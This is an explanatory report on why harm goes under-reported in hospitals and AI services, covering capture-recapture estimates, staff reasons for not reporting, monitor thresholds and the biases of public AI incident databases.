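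Biologists use capture-recapture to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They might catch 200 fish, mark them and put them back. If they later catch 60 fish and 20 of them are marked, the 200 marked fish are probably about a third of the total, so the lake has about 600 fish.

The same reasoning works for harm in a hospital. If one source finds *A* events, another finds *B*, and *M* events are in both, the estimated total *N* is

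$$N \approx \frac{A \times B}{M}$$

Suppose a record review finds 200 events, staff report 60, and 20 events are in both. The estimated total is 200 × 60 / 20 = 600. The two sources together contain 240 different events (200 + 60 − 20), so an estimated 360 are in neither. The estimated capture rate of staff reporting is 60 / 600, or 10%.

Dividing the 20 shared events by the 200 in the record review also gives 10%. The Dutch researchers and the American inspectors used the same method. It works even if the record review misses some events, as long as staff were as likely to report the events the reviewers found as the ones they missed.

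That assumption often fails. Some events are conspicuous, and both sources tend to find them. Imagine that the hospital really had 1,200 events, of which 300 were conspicuous and 900 were hidden:

| | Events | Found by record review | Reported by staff | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 300 | 100 | 60 | 20 |
| Hidden | 900 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,200 | 200 | 60 | 20 |

The researcher sees only the bottom row's 200, 60 and 20, and again calculates 600 events and a capture rate of 10%. The true figures are 1,200 and 5%. Both sources were more likely to include conspicuous events, so they overlapped more than they would have by chance, which lowered the estimated total. Events that leave no trace in either source don't affect the calculation, however many there are.

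The formula gives too low an estimate for the Dutch data. Staff reported 10 of the adverse events and patients reported 9, with one event reported by both. From these numbers the formula estimates 90 adverse events, but the doctors had already found 498. The estimate is unreliable because it depends on a single shared event. A second would have halved it to 45, and with none the formula gives no answer. This case therefore doesn't prove that staff and patients tended to report the same events, but it shows how inaccurate the method can be when the overlap is tiny.

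The formula can also give too high a total when two sources cover different kinds of events and so overlap too little. This may have happened in the Dutch hospitals, where nurses filed most of the staff reports, probably mainly about nursing care, while many adverse events arose from treatment by doctors. The total is also too high if researchers fail to recognise that two descriptions refer to the same event.

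### The reasons people give

*Systematic review of patient safety incident reporting practices in maternity care* (Beecham, Brady and colleagues, 2025) covers 15 studies from seven countries. Staff didn't report incidents because they feared the consequences, had too much work, weren't sure what they had to report, or had heard nothing back when they did report. Studies of other hospital departments list much the same reasons, but it is harder to find out how much each one contributes.

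The American inspectors came closest to explaining why harm goes unreported, because they asked about particular events. Hospital administrators thought staff hadn't realised there was anything to report for 62% of all harm events in 2008. Often nobody had made a visible error, or the harm was a known side effect, or it was so frequent that people had stopped noticing it as harm. Another 25% were of a kind that staff normally reported but hadn't this time. The administrators guessed that staff had been short of time or had assumed a colleague would report it.

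The answers about 2018 are similar. According to TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported*, staff did not consider 46% of the missed events to be harm, and they couldn't distinguish another 20% from the patient's illness. Reporting wasn't standard practice for 16%. Hospitals said their systems should have captured only 8%. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* adds that several hospitals required disclosure only for serious injury or death.

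Fear may have played a part even though the hospitals didn't mention it in these answers. The inspectors asked the hospitals, not the individual nurses or doctors who had kept quiet. An administrator may not know that a nurse was frightened, or may not want to write it on a government form. The surveys are therefore good evidence that many people don't know what to report, but poor evidence of whether fear stops them from reporting.

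In *Analysis of Patient Safety Incident reporting system as an indicator of quality*, a study of critical-care nurses in South Africa, 35 nurses said they had never used their unit's incident reporting system. Seventeen of them said they were afraid, ten said nobody reacted to reports, and eight said they were too busy. These numbers are small, and they exclude the 189 nurses who had used the system but may still have left some incidents unreported.

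Lack of time seems to be a major reason for under-reporting outside hospitals. According to *Is the future of general practice safe for patients?*, England's national database received 8,383 reports from general practice between October 2016 and September 2017, or about one per practice. Staff interviewed in London said they had too little time to report incidents and saw few benefits from doing so.

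People who suspect that nothing will come of their report are often right. Of the 40 events that American hospitals captured in 2008, five led to a change in policy or practice. Of the 48 events captured in 2018 for which inspectors had enough information, hospitals investigated 17 and made improvements after 11.

A 2009 review found that health professionals' knowledge and attitudes were also strongly related to under-reporting of adverse drug reactions. García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues updated that review in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (2023).

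### What a promise not to punish can change

Non-punitive rules directly address one reason on this list, the fear of punishment, but the other reasons can still discourage reporting. Hewitt and colleagues interviewed 85 staff in two divisions of a teaching hospital in Ontario. One nurse in general medicine remembered being "petrified" under the old paper system because she believed three medication errors would lead to discipline. By the time of the interviews, most nurses there accepted that the new electronic system was not punitive. They used it mainly for patients' falls and medication errors, but still rarely reported near misses, which took time to write up and didn't feel like incidents.

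Doctors were less convinced, because they worried about lawsuits and about colleagues who would resent being reported. A hospital that promises not to discipline anyone still can't stop a patient from suing or a colleague from holding a grudge. Legislation can deal with part of this. American law, for example, protects what hospitals tell outside bodies called patient safety organisations.

The other division, which covered obstetrics and newborn care, used the same software differently. Its staff reported communication problems and near misses, a team from several professions investigated them, and people heard what had changed as a result. This suggests that feedback helps, but the division also had a different history with litigation, more joint training, and a system its own staff had introduced. The study can't show which of these made the difference.

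*The impact of a standardized incident reporting system in the perioperative setting* (Heideveld-Chevalking, Calsbeek and colleagues, 2014) describes a voluntary, confidential, no-blame system in the surgical department of a Dutch university hospital, which had most of the features that advocates of non-punitive reporting ask for. Over three years and 67,360 operations, staff submitted 2,563 reports, almost half of them about near misses. Staff reported harm to 0.6% of surgical patients, while a systematic review that the study cites found some form of adverse event in 14%.

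If this hospital were typical, its system would have captured about 4% of the harm. That figure is rough, because the hospital may have been safer than most and the two figures are based on different definitions. There are no figures from before the system began, and it could well have prompted reports that nobody would otherwise have made. But the gap is far too wide to suggest that a no-blame policy makes reporting close to complete. Doctors filed 17% of the reports, though they presumably saw much of what went wrong in surgery.

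The American figures for 2008 give a rough upper limit on what such a policy could achieve. The inspectors calculated that if staff had reported every event of the kinds they normally reported, the capture rate would have risen from 14% to 38%. Even if fear had caused all of those omissions, removing it would have left 62% of the harm unreported, because staff did not see that harm as something to report. The limit could be higher if some staff did recognise the harm but found it safer to act as though they hadn't.

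The remaining reasons for under-reporting need other remedies. A shorter form saves time, and a reply to each report shows that somebody read it. HHS OIG recommended a list of reportable events to reduce doubt about what counts. It interviewed administrators at 34 hospitals, all of which told staff to report any harm, but none had such a list. A list doesn't help with harm that appears only after the patient has gone home, which accounted for 5% of the events in 2008.

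### When more reports are good news

Hospitals still rely on staff reports even though they know the reports are incomplete. A record review may show that a patient received the wrong drug, but the nurse who gave it can explain that two boxes looked alike and stood on the same shelf. Jabin (2026), in *A qualitative, multi-framework methodology for analysing health information technology–related patient safety incidents*, argues that reports are still one of the few practical ways to learn about rare, serious failures. Hospitals that want such accounts should welcome an increase in reports.

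Judging a hospital by its number of incident reports can be misleading, because that number depends on the share of incidents reported as well as on how many occur. Suppose one hospital has 1,000 incidents a year and 3% of them are reported, while another of the same size has 600 and 10% are reported. The first receives 30 reports and the second 60. Ranking them by reports would make the second hospital look twice as dangerous, although it has 40% fewer incidents. If the ranking then brought bad publicity, the second hospital's managers could improve their position fastest by discouraging reporting.

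English regulators have used the national reports to assess hospitals' safety (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015, *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*). But England's care regulator, the Care Quality Commission, treats a readiness to report and learn from incidents as a sign of safety, which would make a practice that sends in one report a year more worrying than one that sends in twenty.

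An increase in reports is not always a good sign. A ward that loses a third of its nurses may have more accidents and file more reports, even if its staff are no more willing to speak up. Ten of the 34 American administrators told the inspectors that their own data were hard to interpret for this reason. A regulator that rewarded high counts would also encourage hospitals to file many trivial reports.

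The surest way to tell whether a rise in recorded harm reflects more harm or better detection is to repeat the independent search. In the two American studies, doctors who reviewed patients' records found that 27% of patients had suffered harm in 2008 and 25% in 2018, so harm had hardly changed. Over the same period, the number of harm events that hospitals captured rose from about 5 to about 12 for every 100 patients, because they were detecting more of the harm, or at least counting it in more places. Someone with access only to the hospitals' systems would have concluded that care had become more than twice as dangerous.

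## How the visibility and number of errors shape what is reported

Hospital staff may report most events of one kind and almost none of another. A patient's fall from bed happens at a definite time and place, often with a nurse in the room. When a doctor mistakes a blood clot in the lung for a chest infection, nothing visible happens, and the doctor goes on to the next patient. Detectability, the chance that someone in a position to report a failure notices it, varies so much between kinds of error that a collection of reports can give a badly distorted picture of what goes wrong most often.

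### Falls and missed diagnoses

Toyabe (2015), in *Characteristics of Inpatient Falls not Reported in an Incident Reporting System*, looked for falls at an 825-bed university hospital in Niigata, Japan, over three months in 2011. Software scanned 640,434 entries in patients' notes for language suggesting a fall, and people then checked the flagged entries and found 164 falls. Staff had filed incident reports on 123 of them (75%). That is far higher than the share of hospital harm in general that gets reported. Two earlier studies of falls that Toyabe cites found rates of about 76% and 80%.

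Staff reported 102 of the 111 falls that someone saw (92%), but only 21 of the 53 that nobody saw (40%). The gap remained when Toyabe adjusted for other differences, such as the patient's sex and whether a doctor or a nurse had recorded the fall.

All 164 falls were in the notes, so someone had eventually learned of each one. Visibility therefore seems to affect people's willingness to report a fall as well as their chance of noticing it. Toyabe explains that staff often hear about an unwitnessed fall by chance, while chatting with the patient, and by then the patient is apparently fine. Staff reported 91% of the falls that caused an injury and 71% of those that didn't. Reporting also varied with who wrote the note: staff reported 116 of the 142 falls that nurses recorded, but 2 of the 16 that doctors recorded.

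The true capture rate for falls must be 75% or lower, because the notes don't record a fall if the patient gets up and tells nobody. The study also covers only one hospital.

Diagnostic errors make up a much smaller share of incident reports than of patient complaints or problems found by reviewing patient files. *A Comprehensive Overview of Medical Error in Hospitals* (de Feijter, de Grave and colleagues, 2012) compared these sources at a 700-bed Dutch teaching hospital, using 736 staff incident reports and 235 patient complaints from 2007 and a review of the files of all 744 patients who died there in 2008. The reviewers had found avoidable harm in 44 of those files. The researchers sorted incidents from all three sources into the same categories, sometimes putting one incident in two or three. Errors of diagnosis or assessment made up 0.8% of the items from incident reports, 9.7% of those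 from complaints, and 16% of those from the files of patients who died.

The files contained about eight diagnostic errors, roughly as many as the whole hospital's incident reports did in a year. But eight is a small number, and such errors are probably more common among patients who died than among patients in general, because a missed diagnosis can kill. The records were anonymous, so the researchers couldn't check whether staff had reported the same eight errors. The complaints also suggest that staff under-report diagnostic errors, and they aren't limited to patients who died. They have their own bias, though, since rude or inconsiderate behaviour made up 22.2% of the items in complaints and 0.3% of those in staff reports.

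De Feijter and colleagues suggest two explanations. Doctors may not know that a diagnosis was wrong, because the truth can take a long time to emerge, or they may know and see no point in reporting something they have already found out. Only the first explanation is about errors being hard to detect, and the study can't show how much each contributes.

The 75% for falls is the share of falls that staff reported, while the 0.8% for diagnosis is the share of reports that concerned diagnosis, so the two figures can't be compared directly. The Quebec chart review used the same measure for both kinds of event, and it also found that staff reported fractures far more readily than diagnostic errors.

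### Why more willingness leaves the picture unchanged

An invented example shows how the ease of noticing errors distorts the mix of reports. A hospital has 1,000 errors in a year, of which 100 are visible and 900 are hidden. People notice 80 of the visible errors (80%) and 18 of the hidden ones (2%). They report 20% of the errors they notice, so the hospital receives 16 reports of visible errors and, on average, 3.6 of hidden ones. Visible errors are 10% of the total but about 82% of the reports.

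Now suppose that a promise not to punish anyone doubles people's willingness to report, from 20% to 40%. The hospital receives 32 reports of visible errors and 7.2 of hidden ones. It has twice as many reports, and visible errors still make up 82% of them.

The reason is that willingness cancels out. Write $N_v$ and $N_h$ for the numbers of visible and hidden errors, $d_v$ and $d_h$ for the chances that someone notices each, and *r* for the chance that a person who notices an error reports it. The visible share of the reports is

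$$\frac{N_v\, d_v\, r}{N_v\, d_v\, r + N_h\, d_h\, r} = \frac{N_v\, d_v}{N_v\, d_v + N_h\, d_h}$$

and *r* no longer appears in it.

| Case | Reports of visible errors | Reports of hidden errors | Visible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 16 | 3.6 | 82% |
| People are twice as willing to report | 32 | 7.2 | 82% |
| People report everything they notice | 80 | 18 | 82% |
| People notice twice as many hidden errors | 16 | 7.2 | 69% |
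| People report every hidden error they notice, but still a fifth of the visible ones | 16 | 18 | 47% |

The cancellation depends on *r* being the same for both kinds of error, which it may not be. If a nurse drops a tray of instruments in front of five colleagues, she gains little by keeping quiet. A doctor who alone realises that he misread a scan can hide the mistake, so a promise of protection might change his behaviour more than hers. The last row of the table shows the extreme case, in which every hidden error that someone notices is reported. Even then, visible errors make up nearly half of the reports but only a tenth of the errors, and 882 of the 900 hidden errors are still missing because nobody noticed them.

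This matters most when managers use the reports to decide what to fix. In the starting case, a manager who ranked problems by the number of reports would put most of the effort into a tenth of the errors. More reports would make the manager more confident in the same wrong ranking. To correct the ranking, the hospital has to find hidden errors another way, such as by rereading a sample of scans.

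### When reports outnumber the people who read them

A reporting system can also fail because it receives more reports than its staff can review. Suppose 120 reports arrive each week and the reviewers can study 100. After a year, 1,040 reports are waiting, and a new one will wait more than ten weeks for review. The reviewers can let the queue grow, spend less time on each report, or leave some unread.

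England's national database of patient safety incidents, the Learn from Patient Safety Events service, receives about 3 million records a year, according to NHS England's *Overview of patient safety event recording systems*. Its predecessor, which closed in 2024, had collected about 30 million over two decades. Most records reach the service automatically from hospitals' own software. According to NHS England's *Reviewing patient safety events and developing advice and guidance*, a national team of clinicians reads about 32,000 records a year, or about 1% of the current intake. The percentage is approximate because the 32,000 dates from when the old database was still running and includes other sources, such as coroners' letters.

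The team mostly reads records of death and severe harm. NHS England's *Quarter 4 2025/26 (January, February, March 2026)* (2026) counts 739,846 incidents with a recorded degree of harm in those three months. Of these, 94.2% involved little or no physical harm, and 7,737 involved severe harm or death. At that rate, about 31,000 incidents a year would be severe or fatal, enough to take up almost all of the team's reading.

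A national reviewer is therefore unlikely to read the record of a near miss, but the record may still be useful. When a serious case worries the team, they search for similar incidents, including harmless ones, and read several thousand more records a year this way. Hospitals can review their own incidents, and bodies such as the Royal College of Emergency Medicine study the records in their field. NHS England cites an estimate that advice from its national reviews saves 160 lives a year.

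Sorting reports by harm is sensible when reviewers are scarce, but it gives low priority to errors whose effects appear late. If a doctor records a missed diagnosis before the patient gets worse, the accurate entry at that moment is "no harm", and the report joins hundreds of thousands of others that are last in line for review. NASA's analysts partly avoid this problem by screening every aviation report, but they receive far fewer.

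Computer security has reached the same limit. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a public database of software flaws, and its analysts previously aimed to add details such as severity to every entry. Submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and NIST (2026) announced that it would now add these details only for flaws that meet certain criteria and list the rest as "lowest priority". Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, as saying that "our ability to keep up is just not there" and that the backlog keeps growing.

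Bad reports take up as much of a reviewer's time as good ones, and sometimes more. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a widely used free program for transferring data. According to LWN, a news site about free software, he estimated that one in six reports of security flaws in curl used to be real, but that the proportion fell to one in 20 or 30 after people began sending in reports written by AI. Stenberg suspected that they were sending them for the money, since curl had offered rewards of up to $10,000. Anything that makes reporting easier or more rewarding, including a promise of immunity, could have a similar but milder effect.

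### Silence after a report

Reviewers with too many reports to read have little time to reply. Health Innovation Network's *Piloting the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF) in General Practice (GP)* (2026) evaluated about 16 teams trying a new approach to incidents in English general practice. It found that practices got no feedback after reporting to the national service. Staff also complained that the service was "clunky" and made them enter everything twice. In the first three months of 2026, 573 of England's 6,235 general practices recorded incidents there, 1,554 in total. NHS trusts, which run the hospitals, recorded 752,570. The lack of feedback can't explain all of that difference, since practices have fewer incidents and double entry alone would discourage reporting.

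Hospital staff often get no feedback on their reports either. *How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From* (Louch, Macrae and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 19 studies of the English health service, including a survey of 267 staff at five hospitals. Of those who had filed a report, 28% said they had received feedback, 33% thought the main problem had been solved, and 60% had seen similar incidents happen again. In the 2025 staff survey of the whole service, 39% did not agree that they were told about changes made in response to reports, according to the charity Patient Safety Learning.

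Health care staff say they are put off reporting when it brings no improvement. A manager interviewed for *Experiences from ten years of incident reporting in health care* said that in that case "the next time we will not report". A doctor made much the same complaint in *Policy implementers’ perspectives of the implementation of the national guidelines*, a study of South African public hospitals.

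Too many reports may plausibly lead to fewer replies and eventually to fewer reports. But these studies record what people say about their motives, and none measured a fall in reporting after the replies stopped. In England, the total number of recorded events has risen every year despite the complaints. A lack of replies could still discourage reporting, but by less than other factors increase it, or it could discourage some groups, such as doctors and general practices, much more than others.

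### How publicity changes the count

People more easily recognise a problem they have just read about. NHS England warns users of its data that publications and campaigns about a neglected risk affect what staff recognise and record. After a campaign, reports of the risk may rise even if the risk hasn't changed.

The Niigata figures illustrate how large the effect could be. Staff there reported 123 of 164 falls. If a poster campaign had persuaded them to report all 164, the number of reported falls would have risen by a third with no increase in actual falls. If the campaign had also prevented a quarter of the falls, the count would have stayed at 123, and the hospital might have concluded that the campaign had failed.

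Publicity changes which problems look common. If two faults each cause 500 incidents a year and staff report 10% of them, the database receives 50 reports of each fault. Then a newspaper writes about one fault, and staff start to report 30% of its incidents. That fault now accounts for 150 of the 200 reports, which may lead to another article, while the other fault looks minor by comparison.

The design of a form can have a similar effect. On England's form, staff indicate whether an incident relates to any of several safety problems that already have large national programmes. Among the incidents where they chose one, pressure ulcers, falls and self-harm were the most common. These categories help the people running the programmes find relevant cases. Most incidents, including any new kind of failure, go under "none of the above", and someone has to read the description to find out what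 happened.

Publicity can still be useful. An investigator who suspects that two drugs have confusingly similar labels may want to publicise the suspicion so that people look harder and send in more examples, which help to explain the problem.

### The 300-to-one ratio

Advocates of near-miss reporting often say there are 300 near misses for every serious injury. The figure comes from H. W. Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company and published it in *Industrial Accident Prevention* in 1931. Heinrich estimated that among 330 similar accidents to the same worker, 300 would cause no injury, 29 would cause a minor one and one would cause a major one. If this were a general law, an organisation could use its number of serious injuries to calculate how many near misses should be reported.

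Safety researchers dispute Heinrich's estimated ratio of accidents without injury to accidents with injury. His original records are no longer available, so nobody can check the estimate. The ratio must also depend on the kind of accident, since falling from a roof is much more likely to hurt someone than tripping on a carpet. In Niigata, 132 falls caused no injury and six caused a moderate or severe one, a ratio of 22 to one.

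Reported incidents give other ratios, depending on what counts as serious. In the English figures for early 2026, there were 115 harmless incidents for every death, 61 for every case of severe harm or death, and fewer than two for every case of any harm. Reported deaths (4,126) outnumbered reported cases of severe harm (3,611), which doesn't fit the usual pyramid, where more serious outcomes are rarer. All these ratios also depend on what people bother to record. If staff report injuries more readily than harmless events, as they did in Niigata, near misses will look rarer in the reports than they are.

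Critics also reject the conclusion, often drawn from the ratio, that preventing many small accidents will prevent serious ones in proportion. This holds only if both have the same causes. A factory can prevent most cut fingers by handing out gloves without changing the risk of an explosion.

There is good evidence that harmless events are usually more common than serious ones, and that is reason enough to collect near misses. The data needed to estimate the ratio of harmless to serious events for AI don't yet exist. Sidhu and colleagues point out that established high-risk industries routinely collect near misses as part of detecting failures, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

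### Automatic detection

Software can look for some of the errors that people miss or don't have time to report, and it isn't affected by fatigue or fear of punishment. But it needs a measurable sign that something has gone wrong, and someone has to decide how strong that sign must be before the software raises an alarm.

The best evidence on AI services comes from *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which analysed hundreds of thousands of incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services between June 2020 and February 2024. These services include the one that gives customers access to OpenAI's models. An "incident" here is a fault in the service, whether or not it harmed anyone. Engineers, customers and other people reported 38.3% of the incidents, and automatic monitors detected the rest. In a comparison group from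 Microsoft's other cloud services, people reported only 13.7%.

Chen and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the youth of the services, 45.9% of which were still in development or preview. Engineers had also adapted many of the monitors from older products. A typical monitor counts failed requests or measures response times, so it works well when a server breaks down but can miss a nonsensical answer that arrives promptly. Among the serious incidents that the researchers studied in depth, 14.5% involved invalid output, including poor answers and faulty content filters, and users often found these.

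The study includes only incidents that a person or a monitor detected. Faults that escaped both are missing from the total, so the 61.7% is not the share of all faults that the monitors caught. The study also covers only one company and ends in early 2024, and the monitors may well have improved since.

Monitors also had a higher rate of false alarms in the AI services, at 11.0% of the incidents they raised, against 3.8% in the other services. Among incidents that people reported, 6.6% were false alarms in the AI services and 4.8% in the others. One of Microsoft's monitors raised an alarm if more than 4% of a service's requests failed within an hour. Lowering that threshold would catch smaller faults but also cause more false alarms, because requests also fail for harmless reasons.

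Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service has 20 real faults in a month. With the threshold at 4%, the monitor catches 12 of them and raises three false alarms. With the threshold at 2%, it catches 18 and raises 60 false alarms. The engineers miss two faults instead of eight, but must investigate 78 alarms instead of 15, and more than three-quarters of the alarms are false. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how serious a missed fault is. The lower threshold may also partly defeat its purpose, because engineers who spend the day on false alarms take longer to deal with real faults. Sidhu and colleagues expect this balance to become harder to maintain as AI systems and their monitors grow.

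The search for falls in Niigata used a very sensitive setting. In an earlier test, the software had found every fall in the notes. In the search, it flagged 10,200 entries, of which only 635 described a fall that had actually happened in the hospital. The rest, about 15 in every 16, were false alarms, mostly assessments of a patient's risk, falls that staff had prevented, and falls at home before admission. Checking 10,200 entries is still far less work than reading all 640,434.

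Toyabe's breakdown also shows that some false alarms could be avoided without losing many useful entries. More than half of the flagged entries mentioned a patient losing balance, but only 66 of those 5,567 entries described a real fall. If the hospital had stopped looking for such language, it would have saved about half of the checking and lost at most 66 of the 635 useful entries. The share of falls missed might have been even smaller, since there were nearly four entries for each fall and another entry could have revealed it.

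This kind of software can only find what has left a trace. Toyabe's software could not detect a fall that nobody had written down, and a monitor that counts failed requests cannot detect a wrong date in a fluent answer. Sidhu and colleagues describe other checks that developers run on model output: real-time filters on conversations, slower and more thorough checks on whatever those filters flag, and periodic reviews of stored logs. These checks look mainly for harmful content or breaches of the developer's rules, and a wrong date doesn't usually count as either.

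Checking whether an answer is true is harder. Chen and colleagues list three methods: asking the model to judge its own answer, training another model on examples labelled by people, and asking the same question several times to see whether the answers agree. In 2025 they considered none of these cheap or fully effective. Repeating the question, for example, does not catch a wrong answer that the model gives every time.

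## Public databases of AI incidents and what their counts mean

The public rarely hears about the faults that a company's own monitors catch, so outsiders who want to know how AI systems fail rely mostly on public databases. The two best known draw on the news. Volunteers send articles to the AI Incident Database. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses language models to sort through the world's news every day.

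Both databases are growing fast. Most entries appear only because a journalist covered the event and a volunteer or a program then picked up the article, so this growth does not by itself show that AI is becoming more dangerous.

### Volunteers and editors

The AI Incident Database accepts any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment "where an AI system is implicated". It therefore includes near misses and unproven allegations. A volunteer who reads about such an event submits the article. A human editor then gives the event a new incident number or, if the event is already on file, adds the article to the existing incident.

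In spring 2026, Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents in the database, based on 5,866 submissions. Just 123 named contributors sent 4,932 of these submissions (84%), and an unknown number of anonymous people sent the rest. Most contributors submit articles they happen to come across, though some set up keyword alerts or search for cases, so the database depends heavily on what a small group of people read.

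The count also depends on what the editors look for. Between February and April 2026 the database gained 109 incident numbers. Atherton, who edits the database, explains in *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) that many came from a search of Balkan news for events it had missed. The database gained 148 more in the next three months, including at least 15 from Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton had noticed reports of AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election and worked backwards through the local press. In the August edition of *AI Incident Roundup* (2026), Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. The 36% rise from one quarter to the next doesn't measure this either, since some of the new entries concern events from as long ago as 2020.

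By mid-November 2026, the AI Incident Database had reached incident number 1828, though it held slightly fewer incidents than that.

### News sorted by language models

The OECD's monitor finds incidents in news articles automatically, without volunteers. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how a news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those covering the same story into an "event". About 1,000 events a day relate to AI. A small language model discards those that seem irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or neither.

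The models then label each article separately, and the event takes the most common label among its articles. If an event was first labeled an incident but two of its three articles are labeled hazards, its label changes to hazard. Finally, software finds the ten most similar summaries on file, and a language model checks whether any of them belongs with the new event.

The OECD defines an incident as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction directly or indirectly harms health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. This category is much broader than near misses, because it doesn't require anything to have gone wrong. For example, the US Federal Reserve named AI as a leading risk to financial stability, and the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* recorded this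 as a hazard on 13 November 2026. The day before, the monitor had recorded a study as an incident. In the study, three AI assistants sometimes sent shoppers to fake or risky retail websites, and the monitor counted the many wrong answers as one event.

The monitor held about 13,664 entries at the end of February 2026, according to the OECD. It held 14,530 in spring (9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards) and about 19,027 by mid-November. From the end of February to mid-November it added an average of about 21 entries a day, while the AI Incident Database added about two.

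### Duplicates and bundles

The monitor collects articles about an event for four days. The OECD warns that articles published later will probably be treated as a separate event. If a man dies in March after long conversations with a chatbot, his family sues in August, and the company settles the following January, each development brings new coverage, so one death could be counted as three incidents. The comparison with earlier summaries should catch some of these repeats.

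The monitor misses many duplicate entries. When Mengesha and colleagues searched it for American cases of chatbots and self-harm in 2025, they found 77 entries. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three separate cases remained.

Human editors make fewer duplicates, but a single entry in the AI Incident Database can cover many harms. According to Atherton, the messaging service Discord reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake after its automated moderation misjudged harmless images, and the database lists this as one entry, incident 1585. Counting entries therefore gives an incident that harmed one person the same weight as one that harmed thousands.

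A change of method can also affect the count. Until November 2024, the OECD sorted articles with older machine-learning techniques. It then switched to language models and began relabelling the older entries, so a difference between counts from before and after that date may partly reflect the new method.

### Two other collections

The AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository also takes submissions from the public. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the repository defines an incident as a sudden event that becomes public and causes or could cause harm. Harms that develop slowly fit this definition poorly, even when someone reports them.

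MIT's AI Incident Tracker takes all its reports from the AI Incident Database and uses language models to classify them under five schemes, including type of harm and cause. It also writes a short reason for each label so that people can investigate its mistakes. According to a description on the AI Incident Database website, the tracker still misclassifies some incidents. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study comparing eight language models with expert reviewers. Better labels would make the database easier to search but would not add incidents that nobody submitted.

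### Which harms become news

Mengesha and colleagues expect the databases to include sudden, dramatic and novel events that clearly involve AI, particularly if the victim speaks English, has money and is willing to speak out. As an example of what the databases would probably miss, they imagine a credit-scoring system in a country where few people speak English. The system marks down everyone in certain postcodes, but no single applicant can afford to challenge it and no journalist writes about it. The lender eventually replaces the system without anyone having named the problem.

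*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* covers 1,331 AI incidents involving children. The OECD's monitor supplied 1,143 of the cases (86%), AIAAIC 141 and the AI Incident Database 47. Two researchers read each case and recorded the main harm to the child. This was sexualised depiction in 316 cases and sexual exploitation in another 131, together about a third of the total, while misinformation was the main harm in only six.

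A typical case of the first kind happened in Almendralejo, Spain, in 2023. Schoolchildren used an app to turn photographs of their classmates into fake nude images, which then spread through messaging groups. The victims were identifiable, and the case soon reached prosecutors and international news agencies. When a homework assistant teaches a child a false date, there is no identifiable victim, and the error doesn't reach prosecutors or the press.

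The ranking therefore can't show that misinformation harms few children or that slow harms are rare. The researchers did find some slow harms, including 79 cases of addiction or compulsive use. But every case came from a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, and none from a child's own account.

The third of cases that involve sexual abuse are still just as serious. The databases provide good evidence that such abuse happens and plenty of detail about how, but poor evidence of how common it is compared with harms that attract less attention.

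### Three reasons a count can rise

In *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, Booth (2026) writes that reports to the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year between 2022 and 2024, and that there were more reports in the first ten months of 2025 than in all of 2024. Atherton told Booth that the rise partly reflected closer media scrutiny of AI.

The number of entries is exposure multiplied by harm per use and by the capture rate, so a change in any of the three can double it. In this invented example, a database starts with 20 entries and has 40 a year later:

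| Possible explanation | Uses | Harms per million uses | Share of harms recorded | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year | 100 million | 10 | 2% | 20 |
| People use AI more | 200 million | 10 | 2% | 40 |
| AI does more harm per use | 100 million | 20 | 2% | 40 |
| Journalists pay more attention | 100 million | 10 | 4% | 40 |
| AI becomes safer but much more popular | 400 million | 5 | 2% | 40 |

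In the last row, each use is half as likely to cause harm, but twice as many people are hurt. In practice, several of these changes probably happen at once.

The OECD also shows incidents and hazards as a share of all AI news, and that share has fallen. This measure helps to correct for the growing attention to AI, but the volume of news is a poor measure of how much AI is used. If newspapers print more stories about AI companies' share prices, the share of news about incidents will fall even if AI does just as much harm. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the coverage into 14 themes and finds that some are gaining share while others are losing it. These shifts help track what the media cover, but a theme can lose share simply because another has become more newsworthy.

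Crash counts for self-driving cars are easier to interpret because American regulators require companies to report certain crashes, so a rise is less likely to reflect a change in willingness to report. Reports of crashes involving property damage or, less often, injury rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the cars drove about 57 million miles in the first year and 187 million in the second, so the rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 crashes per million miles.

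The industry's total mileage for 2025 is partly guesswork, inferred from the mileage of one company, Waymo. Waymo's share of the total was taken as the average of two estimates, 49% (its share of miles) and 68% (its share of crash reports). With either estimate alone, the crash rate would still have fallen, to roughly 4.4 or 7.5 crashes per million miles.

### From a question to a trend

Reporting is not compulsory for most AI harms, and there is no measure of use, such as miles driven, for converting a count into a rate. Mengesha and colleagues propose a method for estimating both the number of harms and the amount of use from whatever public data exist.

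The first step is to define exactly what to count, using a template called SORT (Subject, Opportunity, Risk event and Timeframe). "Are chatbots harming people in crisis?" is too vague to answer with a number. The SORT version is limited to conversations in which American users seek support from an AI system over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The number to find is how many of these, per calendar year, involve the system encouraging such thoughts or behaviour or failing to discourage them. Counting only teenagers, or only deaths, would give quite different numbers.

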